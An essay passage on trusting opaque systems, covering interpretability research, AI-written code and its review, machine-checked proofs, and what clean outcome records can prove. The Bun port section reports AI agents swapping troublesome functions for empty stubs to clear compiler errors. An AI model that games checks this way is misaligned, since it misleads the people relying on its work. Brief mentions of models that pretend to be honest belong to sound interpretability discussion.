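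The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing their favourites from each generation. They had no fixed target and could change their minds along the way. The researchers gave a second network the same architecture, started it from random weights, and trained it in the standard way to copy the first one's output.

In the Picbreeder network, symmetry appears early, and later neurons add features such as the eyes and mouth to both sides at once. Changing a single weight can widen the mouth or close one eye, and the picture still looks like a skull. The trained network, by contrast, is a patchwork that becomes symmetrical only at the final output, and changing its weights only distorts the picture. Kumar and colleagues call this pattern a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that the network handles one idea in several disconnected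 places, and "entangled" means that changing one thing disturbs others that should be independent.

These two networks produce indistinguishable pictures of a skull, so someone who wanted only that picture would have no reason to prefer either one. If they later wanted a skull with a wider mouth, they could adjust a weight in the first network but might have to retrain the second. Parnas judged his modules similarly, by how much of a program someone had to alter when a decision changed.

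Saha and colleagues' results suggest that the trained network might look orderly if examined differently. Kumar and colleagues anticipated this possibility, so they redrew the neurons' activity along other axes and changed many weights at once in random directions. The trained network still looked disordered, while the Picbreeder network still changed in sensible ways. Neither check was a directed search for particular functions like the one Saha and colleagues ran, so the trained network may still have order that the checks missed, but that claim now needs evidence.

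Going from skulls to language models is a bigger leap. Kumar and colleagues point to GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, which correctly added three numbers of pencils, pens and erasers but got the same sum wrong when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. They admit that such errors can become rare or disappear in larger models, but argue that this wouldn't prove the larger models are better organised inside, since the network trained to draw the skull also produces a perfect image. That is true, but it also means the absence of errors can't count as evidence for their view.

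Kumar and colleagues do not claim that all training must have this effect, and they suspect that pursuing a single fixed target is part of the cause. This fits Kashtan and Alon's earlier experiments, in which circuits developed modules when their goals kept changing. If Kumar and colleagues are right, a developer who wants layers may have to train for them from the start, because later analysis cannot find layers that the network does not have.

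### A chip with known layers

Researchers can also fail to find layers that do exist. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers. The chip has 3,510 transistors, and engineers know exactly how they form gates, registers and an adder. Jonas and Kording could record everything the chip did while it ran three video games, which few neuroscientists have ever come close to doing with a brain.

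In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time in a simulated chip and found some that only one game needed. A transistor that only *Donkey Kong* needed performed some basic operation that the other games did not use. A neuroscientist might call it a *Donkey Kong* transistor, although no part of the chip is devoted to that game. Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose activity tracked the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel but which had no special role in producing it. The methods found real patterns in the data but did not recover the levels at which engineers understand the chip.

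This study is mainly evidence against the methods, though it is sometimes taken as a reason for despair. If someone looks for layers in a network and finds none, the methods may have missed them. The study also casts doubt on some positive findings, since a part that matters for one task and not another might be like the transistors that only seemed specific to *Donkey Kong*. Saha and colleagues' test is stricter because it requires two parts with opposite effects, but it does not show what either part computes.

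Researchers would do better to guess that certain transistors form an adder, then change the values inside it and see whether the sums change accordingly. To make that guess, they need the idea of an adder. Experimenters have almost unlimited access to neural networks, as Geiger and colleagues point out, but they still need the concepts to form such guesses.

### A mapping for every algorithm

If a researcher does have an algorithm in mind, there is a danger of finding it everywhere. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that, without limits on the translation, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task, under these further assumptions:

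- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
- No stage of the network loses information about its input.
- At every stage, some pattern of activity would produce each possible output.
- The network is large enough to match the algorithm's steps in order.

If a stage of the network still contains all the information about the input, a sufficiently complicated translation can calculate any intermediate result from it. After someone changes that result, the translation can also find a pattern of activity that makes the network give the required answer. The equation for causal abstraction then holds because of the translation's calculations, even if the network never calculates the intermediate result itself.

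This result does not apply to the second adding network because its middle neurons lose information. They keep only a + b and c, and no translation could recover b + c from those. But such loss may be unusual. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random starting weights almost certainly keeps all the information in its input, if one ignores rounding.

One experiment gave language models sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which the models should complete with "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks the order in which the names appear and picks the right one. Researchers usually score how well a network matches an algorithm by the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. With a flexible translation, untrained models with random weights scored 100 percent, even though they could not do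 the task.

When Sutter and colleagues allowed only translations similar to a rotation, the score rose during training roughly in line with the model's own ability, which seems closer to what a real mechanism would produce. They were inclined to trust this result but said they could not formally justify the restriction. They called the problem a dilemma, because allowing only linear translations may miss information that the network stores in another way, while allowing any translation makes the test uninformative.

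Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. They grant that a network implements, in a minimal sense, every algorithm that passes the test, because a researcher can use the translation to control the network as the algorithm predicts. But they deny that every such claim is a good explanation. People usually want to know what a system will do beyond the cases they have already seen, with new inputs or after further training, and a contrived translation is unlikely to help them predict that.

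Sutter and colleagues' own results support this reply. When they tested a flexible translation on sentences with names that were not in its training data, it no longer worked well. Both groups consider performance on new cases central, although Geiger and colleagues think the right limits on a translation may vary between systems and tasks.

An operator should probably side with Geiger and colleagues. She does not need to settle what it means for a network to implement an algorithm, but she does need an account that will hold on inputs nobody has tried. The bracket circuit meets this standard well because it correctly predicted what would happen in longer lists. It was also read directly from neurons and connections, so its fit to the network does not depend on an elaborate translation. The linear maps of Saha and colleagues meet the standard only partly. They worked on new trials and failed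 on scrambled answers, as they should have, but they show where a function is, not how the network performs it.

### How far reverse engineering can go

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain how trained networks work. Its most ambitious aim is to reverse engineer a whole model. Gao defended that aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), arguing that it matters most when two explanations fit the same behaviour. For example, an honest model and one pretending to be honest might give the same answers in every test. Amodei described a more limited goal in 2025, writing that Anthropic wanted interpretability to reliably detect most problems in its models by 2027.

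Other researchers have adopted more modest goals. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, also from December 2025, Neel Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that they had moved away from complete reverse engineering and towards problems where they could measure progress. Earlier that year, they had tried to detect harmful requests using sparse autoencoders, a popular tool that breaks a network's activity into features. A much simpler linear test of the activity worked better on new kinds of request. Such a test can be very useful to someone who doesn't understand how the network works, provided that it flags the right requests.

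Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott went further in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), arguing that years of work had produced little of practical use and that large models are probably too complex to reduce to a description a person could grasp. They recommended starting with patterns across the whole network rather than its smallest parts, as scientists do when studying other complex systems.

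Gao and colleagues concede much of this, saying that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". They expect the circuits for complex behaviour to be enormous even if such descriptions exist, and think people may need automated help to understand them. As a compromise, they suggest building sparse models of narrow but important behaviours, such as deception or the refusal of requests.

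Nobody can hold a full description of a computer in mind either, so the critics' point about compression is less decisive than it sounds. The disagreement is about whether trained networks divide into parts with short descriptions and few enough connections between them. The evidence so far is mixed. Small networks have some separable functions, and forcing networks to be sparse makes simple mechanisms readable, but nobody has yet divided a leading model into parts that different specialists could study independently.

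The less ambitious programme also suits operators better, since they do not have to understand everything. A bank that uses a model to answer customers might care a lot about how the model handles requests to move money and hardly at all about how it writes poetry. But even if researchers can explain 95 percent of a model's behaviour, the dangerous behaviour may be in the other 5 percent, especially if it occurs only in rare circumstances.

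### Descriptions without guarantees

The bracket circuit comes closest to having a contract, which could be written as "if the list is short enough and no stray opening bracket comes before it, the model will close the list correctly." A logic gate's contract has the same form.

The manufacturer of a logic gate designs it to meet a specification and rejects chips that do not. Gao and colleagues instead found a mechanism in a finished network and said they were "reasonably confident" that it explained the model's behaviour on their examples. They could not promise that other parts of the network would never interfere with it. They also acknowledged that holding the rest of the network at average values is an imperfect test of whether a circuit reflects how the model works.

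Engineers can also combine contracts. Researchers have described separate mechanisms for quotation marks, brackets and variables, but they have not shown that these descriptions combine to explain how a model writes a whole program. Saha and colleagues' method is designed to separate two functions and offers little guidance on how to recombine them.

A contract also specifies what people may rely on after a change. When a company retrains a model, nothing in ordinary training preserves the mechanism researchers studied. The two skull networks show that different mechanisms can produce the same output. A retrained model may likewise close brackets just as well in a different way, which would make the old description false even if every output looked the same. A company could repeat the researchers' interventions after each update and refuse to release a model that no longer responded as expected.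 That would make a description more like a contract, but only for the mechanisms people had found and the changes they had thought to test.

Researchers' findings about the inside of trained networks are therefore descriptions, some of them very good. A programmer who knew about the bracket circuit could explain why the model left out a bracket in a long list, and could shorten the list or add a check to the surrounding program. But she could not assume that the next version of the model would fail at the same length.

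## Code and proofs written by AI

Language models usually divide their code into functions and modules, like the human-written programs they learned from. Premise 3, that systems designed by machine learning will keep their layers, is therefore mostly true of AI-written code. Premise 1 is harder to defend here, because code can have layers without anyone knowing what is in them.

### The quarrel of 2026

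In *You Already Live in an Illusion. Get Over It*, Stephan Schmidt (2026) writes that senior engineers at companies he helps to adopt AI tell him, "I cannot ship code I do not understand." He replies that they never understood it. For example, an inexperienced programmer who puts one loop inside another expects the processor to run both loops. The compiler, which translates the program for the processor, may replace them with a single instruction. The program works even though the programmer is wrong about how it runs. Schmidt concludes that programmers have always trusted stable layers rather than their own understanding.

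He expects AI to become the next such layer. In 2008 he managed developers who spent a lot of time tuning Java's garbage collector, the part that frees unused memory, and consultants charged tens of thousands of euros to help. Today hardly anyone thinks about it. He believes the failures of AI-written code, such as apps with no login check, will fade in the same way. He thinks engineers are really defending their control, which they can exercise through a written specification instead of the code.

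In *Cognitive Debt and the Future of Programming*, Vivek Haldar calls abstraction "a license to forget". Nobody can keep the compiler, the operating system and the processor in mind while writing an app, so he wants people to understand the right layer in enough detail for the decision they face. He compares lost understanding to a loan, which a start-up might sensibly take on if it knows the risk. He is more cautious than Schmidt, and concedes that people usually can't yet throw away an AI's code and regenerate it from a description.

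Simon Wardley, who writes about business strategy, thinks AI-written code differs from earlier layers because delegation has "extended to comprehension". He describes a company as a chain of people in which an executive who never reads code relies on managers who once wrote it and on senior developers who check the juniors' work. Developers have always delegated to libraries and compilers too. But with AI-written code, nobody in the chain worked out why the code is the way it is, and the model can only offer a plausible explanation afterwards.

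Lorin Hochstein, the engineer who writes Surfing Complexity, compared this view with two others. By his account, Adam Jacob thinks AI is too useful to go away, and Bruce Perens thinks Wardley's fear has partly come true already, since many developers fundamentally misunderstand processors and operating systems. Hochstein considers all three views correct. In his view, people have long had only partial knowledge of complex technology, and AI will make this worse. One of his readers wrote that he used to be an expert on his own layer, know a little about the neighbouring layers and ignore the rest. He asked which part he is supposed to master now that a model writes his code.

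Schmidt's example of the two loops doesn't answer him. The programmer in it is wrong about how the processor does the work but right about what her program computes, and the people who maintain the compiler know the rest. Someone who accepts AI-written code without reading it may be wrong about what her own program does, and there may be nobody else to ask. A garbage collector serves millions of programs, so a few specialists can understand it for everyone, but one company's payroll program has no such specialists.

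### Programs without a theory

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued in "Programming as Theory Building" (1985) that the main product of programming is a theory in the programmers' minds, and that the code and documents are secondary. Programmers who have this theory can explain how the program relates to the world and why each part is the way it is, and they can see how to fit in a change. People might lose this understanding when AI writes the code.

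Naur's example was a compiler that a second team wanted to extend. The team had the full code, extensive documents and advice from the original team. Several times it proposed patches that would have spoiled the design, although the documents discussed the facilities it needed. The original team spotted the problem at once and found simple solutions within the existing structure. Years later, after other programmers had worked on the compiler without that guidance, the original structure was still visible, but additions had made it ineffective.

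Naur considered a program dead once the team that held its theory had broken up, even if the program still ran. He thought that nobody could rebuild the theory from documents alone, and that a new team might do better to write the program again. If he was right, the weaker version of premise 1 omits a limit on what readers can recover. A competent reader can often work out what old code does and how, but may not learn why its programmers rejected the alternatives.

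It is possible that nobody ever had the theory of a program written by AI. Developers who direct an AI agent do leave a transcript of what they asked for and what they rejected, which is more than most programmers used to leave. This may help, though Naur's second team also had plenty to read and still lacked the theory. AI has made his remedy of starting again much easier, but having a model rewrite the program does not give a person the theory.

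### How a model differs from a compiler

Schmidt's prediction depends on how closely a code-writing model resembles a compiler. A compiler's input has a defined meaning, because the rules of the programming language determine what "add this wage to the total" does, apart from some cases that languages such as C deliberately leave open. But an instruction to a model to "pay overtime at one and a half times the usual rate" does not settle whether a bonus counts towards the usual rate. The model's code has to do one or the other, and the payroll manager may not discover which until an employee complains. Human programmers face the same ambiguity, but afterwards someone remembers making the choice.

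The compiler must also preserve this meaning. In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested C compilers on random programs and reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. They could identify these as bugs because C has a definition to check against. The CompCert compiler comes with a machine-checked proof that its output behaves as the source program requires, and the testers found no wrong results from the parts the proof covered. Nobody could prove the same of a model that works from ordinary English, because its instructions have no exact meaning to preserve.

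Schmidt rightly says that programmers need predictability more than determinism. The language Go, for instance, deliberately randomises the order in which a program goes through certain collections of data. This is harmless because Go doesn't guarantee an order, and programmers know not to rely on one. If a model writes the payroll program twice, the two versions may also differ, but nothing specifies which differences are acceptable.

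When a compiled program goes wrong, a programmer can usually trace the fault to a line she wrote. She can also trace a fault in AI-written code to a particular line, which is a great advantage over the trained pump controller and its 4,545 numbers. But she can't trace that line back to whatever in the model produced it.

If a compiler translates a loop wrongly, its engineers can find the faulty rule, correct it and add a test. Schmidt expects a small number of people at Anthropic and OpenAI to care about such things on everyone else's behalf. They can retrain a model or change its instructions so that it leaves out a login check less often, but they can't look up the rule that made it do so. The code itself therefore still matters. People seldom read a compiler's output because they have good reasons to trust it, and they don't yet have equally good reasons to trust a model's output.

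### The port of Bun

In one large project, the input did have an exact meaning because it was already a program. Bun is software for running JavaScript outside a web browser. *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, by Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner (2026), describes how AI agents translated Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust. Zig requires programmers to release memory themselves, and Bun's developers had repeatedly made mistakes doing so. Rust's compiler prevents many such mistakes. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner used a pre-release version of the company's Claude Fable 5, so he was not a neutral observer.

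The Zig version had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with the model how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and the model turned the discussion into a guide. After a trial on three files, up to 64 copies of the model worked on all 1,448 files. One copy translated a file, two looked for faults in the translation without seeing the first copy's reasoning, and another applied the corrections.

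None of the resulting code worked at first. The agents had to fix about 16,000 compiler errors, and they replaced troublesome functions with empty ones until Sumner changed the reviewers' instructions. They then worked through Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks and apply equally to both versions. Eleven days after the start, every test passed on all six platforms and Sumner merged just over a million new lines. He puts the cost at about $165,000 and estimates that three engineers would have needed a year.

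The tests still missed at least 19 faults, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In Bun's Zig code, an instruction that added a file to a list was inside a check called `assert`. The agents translated the check as `debug_assert!`, which Rust removes from the finished product along with everything inside it. The file was never added to the list, and some web developers' pages broke when they edited them. The fault did not appear in the version that developers use for debugging.

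In another case, an agent set a size to 64 where the original had used a much larger number, and left a comment saying this was a placeholder. This cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects reached the limit. The mistake got through even though anyone who read that line could have seen it.

Sumner monitored the agents, checked that the AI reviewers were catching discrepancies, and read a lot of the Rust alongside the original Zig, but he did not read all million lines. Claude Code has run on the new version since June. Simon Willison (2026) confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust source files inside the program.

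Sumner says that anyone who understands the Zig code will understand the Rust, though he did not measure what his team understood. His claim is plausible because he had the agents copy the old structure closely. In Naur's terms, people who held the theory of the program were still there, and the agents left that theory mostly intact. The port is good evidence that AI can preserve layers that people designed. It is much weaker evidence about programs that an AI writes from a short description, which have no earlier version to compare them with.

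### Who reads the code

Most AI-written code arrives in smaller pieces, and colleagues are supposed to check them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues can review before adding them to a program. By April 2026 the average developer made 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The company labelled about 90 percent of pull requests as AI-authored.

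Total volume grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19 to 84 percent. If these shares and the growth in volume are measured from roughly the same months, about nine times as many changes had no human reviewer. People were also less thorough when they did review. The share of pull requests with a human reviewer's written comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent, while the share approved without comment stayed at about half.

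He and his colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures can miss slow damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain. The study also did not test whether anyone understood the code. Review comments are not a reliable sign of understanding, because a reviewer may read every line and approve without comment, or may comment after noticing only a badly chosen name.

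Open-source projects show a similar decline in commenting. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, examined AI-related projects from 224 organisations. Compared with the rate for all changes in early 2024, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen by June 2026 to 36 percent on changes with signs of AI use and 46 percent on other changes, so AI authorship can't be the whole explanation. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by people and AI together closed without any explicit review. Those from contributors with little ownership of the code were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members.

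Haldar worries about making people into monitors at all. He cites Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", which argued that automating the routine part of a job leaves people with the rare, difficult part and takes away the practice that prepared them for it. Programmers who stop writing code still have to catch an AI's occasional mistakes, but they learned to recognise such mistakes by writing code.

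### Testing what people understood

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested understanding directly. They asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half could consult an AI assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write the full solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, that covered the ideas behind Trio, reading code and finding errors. The quiz excluded writing code so that syntax mistakes would not affect the scores.

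The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 (p = 0.010) and was not significantly faster. It averaged about 50 percent, compared with about 67 percent for the group without AI, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill people most need to check an AI's work. Participants without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to solve them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned.

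How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a lot. Four participants just had it write the code, and they finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, but scored 39 percent. Seven asked only about concepts and scored 65 percent in 22 minutes. Two had the AI write the code and then questioned it until they understood, and they scored 86 percent in 24 minutes. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the higher scores may reflect the programmers' curiosity rather than how they used the AI. If the pattern holds, though, a few extra minutes of questions could preserve much of the understanding that programmers lose when they have AI write their code.

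The trial measured how well people learned a new tool in about half an hour. It didn't test whether a team understands a system it has run for a year, which is closer to what Naur meant by a theory. To test that kind of understanding, Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors pick a piece of work at an AI company and question the people responsible, without letting them use AI to answer. For each important aspect of the work, at least one of them would have to show adequate understanding. If they failed, the company would pause any release that depended on the work until they had fixed the gap in their understanding.

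This is close to an examination in premise 1. A team can divide the knowledge, and no one has to explain the inner workings of a trained model beyond what the field already knows. It is stricter than the recoverable version because the team must have understood the work when they approved it. Programmers who approved code without understanding it would fail, even if they could work everything out in an afternoon. That may be reasonable for software that trains the next AI model but excessive for a payroll report.

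Auditors could learn a good deal from a small sample. If a share f of a company's work would fail and auditors choose n pieces at random, the chance that they find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If a quarter of the work were failing, 17 audits would have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure. Reaching the same chance would take 90 audits if only 5 percent were failing. No company has tried the scheme, and Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that their grading standards are immature.

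### What a machine-checked proof establishes

For some work, people may not need to understand the code or trust the reviewers, because a machine can check a proof that the code is correct. Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, with a program that checks them. A small core of this program accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions and axioms by fixed rules. The same rules apply whether the author is a professor or a language model, even if the author is trying to deceive.

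A proof in Lean shows that a statement is true, but people may still not know why. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check well over a thousand cases. Georges Gonthier completed a machine-checked version in 2005, which removed most remaining doubts, but mathematicians still have no short explanation of why four colours are enough. AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying matrices similarly lacks a short explanation of why it works.

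The formal statement may also differ from what its author meant. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. Suppose someone wants to prove that a company is solvent and writes

revenue − costs ≥ 0,

with both amounts as natural numbers. Lean will accept a proof, and would do so for a bankrupt company too. The proof contains no error. The mistake is in the statement, and only someone who knows both the definition and the purpose of the exercise will notice it.

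In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs. According to The Next Web, the company warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors. For the formalised results, mathematicians can leave the steps to the proof checker and check whether the formal definitions and theorem match the manuscript's claims. This takes much less work when the theorem is a famous conjecture whose statement many people know than when the model has introduced its own definitions. Mathematicians still have to read the argument to learn a method they can use elsewhere.

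### Whether the specification is the layer that matters

A proof can cover every possible list, which no number of tests could do for Flint's sorting network. For a sorting program, the specification needs only two conditions:

1. No item in the output is larger than the item after it.
2. The output contains exactly the same items as the input, each the same number of times.

The second condition is essential because a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy the first. Anyone who understands both conditions, and has a proof that the program always finishes and meets them, knows what it will return for every list. They do not need to read the program, even if an AI wrote it and the code is incomprehensible. The verified specification is the layer that matters here, unless the user also needs the answer quickly. A program that took a century could still meet both conditions,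 because neither limits running time.

Specifications for real systems are longer. In 2009 the developers of seL4, the core of an operating system, completed a proof that its 8,700 lines of C did what their specification required. The specification was written at a higher level than the code, but at about 4,900 lines it was still too long to take in at a glance. The developers also assumed that the hardware worked as described, so their proof could not have revealed Spectre.

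An operator could do much of her job from a verified specification. She could predict what the system would do in any case the specification covers. If the system did something harmful, she would know to look for a mistake in the specification, a false assumption or a fault in a lower layer. If the specification was wrong, she could correct it and ask the AI for a new program and proof. This is roughly the future that Schmidt and Haldar describe, with people trusting the program because of its proof, though they trust compilers for other reasons.

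However, few programs have specifications this complete. Bun's tests are a partial specification, and they did not check that the list contained the file that `debug_assert!` removed. A payroll specification would have to capture tax law, union agreements and the company's own customs, including what counts as the usual rate of pay. Someone has to know how these rules relate to the people being paid, and no checker can supply that part of Naur's theory.

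The difficulty returns if the company also has an AI write the specification. A manager could type a paragraph about overtime, and the AI could return several thousand lines of specification, a program, and a valid proof that the program meets the specification. If nobody read the specification, the proof would show only that the program agrees with the AI's interpretation of the manager's paragraph.

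## What outcome reports can establish

An operator still has a program's results when nobody has read the program and no proof covers it. Premise 4 of the objection is that outcome reports cover whatever stays opaque. For example, researchers still argue about exactly how general anaesthetics cause unconsciousness, but a patient has excellent reasons to expect to wake up.

### Results, records and explanations

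Suppose a driverless taxi brakes hard with nothing ahead of it, and a cyclist runs into the back of it. The company's outcome report would count this as one crash over the total miles its taxis drove. A process record would show what led to the crash, including the sensor readings, the software version and the moment of braking. An explanation of mechanism would identify what in the network turned those readings into a decision to brake, and under what conditions it would do so again.

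A process record can be enough to fix a fault. If the log shows that a sensor registered an obstacle that wasn't there, a mechanic can replace the sensor. Outsiders can also use the logs to check whether the company counted its crashes honestly. Premise 4 concerns only outcome reports, but many arguments for trusting opaque systems also rely on process records or someone's knowledge of the mechanism.

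### Trusting a reliable process

Durán and Formanek (2018) make one such argument in *Grounds for trust*, which is about computer simulations. A simulation may go through too many steps for anyone to see them all, let alone check them. If scientists had to check every step before believing a result, they could believe hardly anything a large simulation produced.

Durán and Formanek's answer, computational reliabilism, adapts a theory of knowledge to simulations. The theory, the philosopher Alvin Goldman's reliabilism, holds that people are justified in holding a belief if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, even if they can't say how the process works. Goldman compared such a process to a reliable espresso machine. If the machine makes a good cup today, tomorrow's will probably be good too, whereas an unreliable machine makes a good cup only by luck.

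Someone still has to establish that the simulation is reliable. Durán and Formanek give four sources of evidence:

- Verification and validation. Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares its results with the real world.
- Robustness analysis, in which researchers see whether several different models agree.
- The past successes and failures of the techniques used.
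- The judgment of experts.

Two very different simulations of an epidemic in Italy are an example of robustness. They agreed closely on when infections would peak. The simulation with less detail about who meets whom gave a 5 to 10 percent higher share of people affected, and the researchers could explain why.

Durán and Formanek consider expert judgment weak evidence by itself, and they consider verification and validation much stronger evidence. They also want reasons for trusting each source, though they admit they can't say where this chain of reasons ends.

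Only part of this evidence consists of outcome reports. Verification requires written equations, and developers often train a network because they can't write equations for the task. Durán and Formanek think their account could extend to other uses of computers, given suitable methods for establishing reliability. But much of their strongest source of evidence is unavailable for a trained network, so their argument supports trust without full transparency better than it supports trust in results alone.

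They also answer Julian Newman, who argued that well-built software isn't opaque, because its modules help people find and correct errors. They reply that good software engineering creates some opacity by hiding details, as Parnas recommended. This is true, but a programmer who needs those details can usually open the module and read the code.

### Drugs that worked before anyone knew why

Medicine provides better support for premise 4. People took aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain. Doctors have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for more than half a century, and researchers are still unsure why it works. According to its leaflet, modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, works by an unknown mechanism. Regulators approve such drugs because trials show that patients do better with them than without.

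Explanations have sometimes misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they reasoned that removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that this theory was false. Researchers also hoped that high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A would protect people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped their trial early because people taking the supplements had more lung cancer and more deaths.

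When doctors understand a disease poorly, a well-tested opaque program may be safer to rely on than a plausible theory. If a readable program misses more tumours than an opaque one, choosing it for its readability harms patients. A doctor's judgment is also partly opaque, and it is harder to test on 10,000 cases than a program is.

A randomised trial produces a far better outcome report than most operators have. The researchers choose in advance what to measure, assign patients to treatments at random and compare the groups. A company that reports only that its customers are satisfied has taken none of these steps.

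People may be able to rely on even an accurate prediction only for the use they tested. Rich Caruana and colleagues describe models trained on hospital records that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The records were correct, but hospitals had sent the patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. If a hospital had used the prediction to decide who could go home, it would have withdrawn the treatment that lowered these patients' risk.

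A careful trial of that decision could have shown the danger even if no one understood the model. But researchers noticed the problem because a readable model trained on the same data contained the pattern as a rule. Outcome reports would have revealed the mistake later, possibly after patients had died.

A 2025 review of this debate, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act on their own, but not against all medical AI that lacks an explanation. This seems right, since a doctor who uses a program only for advice can combine that advice with what she knows about the patient.

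### Intellectual debt

In *Intellectual Debt*, Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain (2019) used the title phrase to describe using answers now and leaving the explanation for later. He thought such debt was sometimes acceptable, and agreed that it would be absurd to refuse a life-saving drug because nobody knew how it worked. But he worried that machine learning would spread this practice from medicine to almost everything, and that the debts would build up where systems interact.

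For example, two drugs may each be safe in their own trials but dangerous when taken together. A hundred drugs form 4,950 pairs, and many more combinations of three or more. Nobody can run a trial of every combination, so doctors discover many interactions only after patients have taken the drugs together.

Zittrain also tells the story of two booksellers on Amazon. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen learned that the cheapest copy of a used book about fly genetics cost more than $1.7 million. One seller was setting its price each day at 99.83 percent of the other's, presumably to undercut it slightly. The other charged about 127.06 percent of the first seller's price, perhaps because it had no copy and planned to buy one if somebody ordered. Each round multiplied the prices by

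0.9983 × 1.2706 ≈ 1.268.

At that rate, a $50 book would pass $1.7 million in 44 days. Either rule might have looked sensible when tested against ordinary competitors, and both sellers had thousands of good reviews.

Neither rule was opaque, and Zittrain doubted that any machine learning was involved. Systems can therefore interact badly even when people understand each one. But these rules were so simple that Eisen could work out both from a few days of prices. If two trained networks had set the prices, he might have seen them rise without being able to say why or when they would stop.

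This objection doesn't undermine the drug trials, because each can be an accurate report on a single drug. But it weakens premise 4 when someone combines many such reports and concludes that the whole system is safe, which is what Christiano feared.

### What a clean record proves

How much a good record can prove about a single system is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that a system has run n times without failing, and that each run has the same unknown probability p of failure, regardless of what happened in the others. The probability of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate reasonably compatible with this record, statisticians often look for the value at which so clean a record would occur only 5 percent of the time:

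(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

After 300 runs without a failure, an operator can say with 95 percent confidence that the system fails at most about once in 100 runs. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 runs would be less than 5 percent. The probability that the rate is below 1 in 100 may differ from 95 percent, because it also depends on what the operator had reason to believe beforehand.

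The bound can be uncomfortably high. If none of the 3,000 patients in a drug trial suffers liver failure, the true rate could still be 1 in 1,000. At that rate, 1,000 of every million people who took the drug would suffer liver failure.

Each failure raises the bound. It is about 4.7/n with one failure in n runs and about 6.3/n with two. An operator who has seen one failure needs over 1.5 times as many runs to support the same claim as an operator who has seen none.

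### One failure in a billion hours

Some safety-critical systems must meet a limit of one failure per billion hours. An operator would need 3 billion hours of testing without a failure to show that a system meets this limit, or about 340,000 years for one unit. A thousand units running day and night would still need about 340 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a standard ten times stricter, one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A single unit that just met this standard would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 units on test, the first failure would take about 114 years, and one failure is too little evidence for a confident estimate.

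They also considered shortening the testing by extrapolating from a program's improvement as programmers find and remove bugs. In one experiment, a program failed on 98 percent of inputs at first and on less than 0.1 percent after several bugs had been removed. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the standard, and finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years.

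Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and to use the output that most versions agree on. If each version fails once in a million runs and they fail independently, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. Butler and Finelli point out that this calculation depends entirely on independence. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Shared failures too rare to appear in a test could also be common enough to break the standard. If two versions failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal it.

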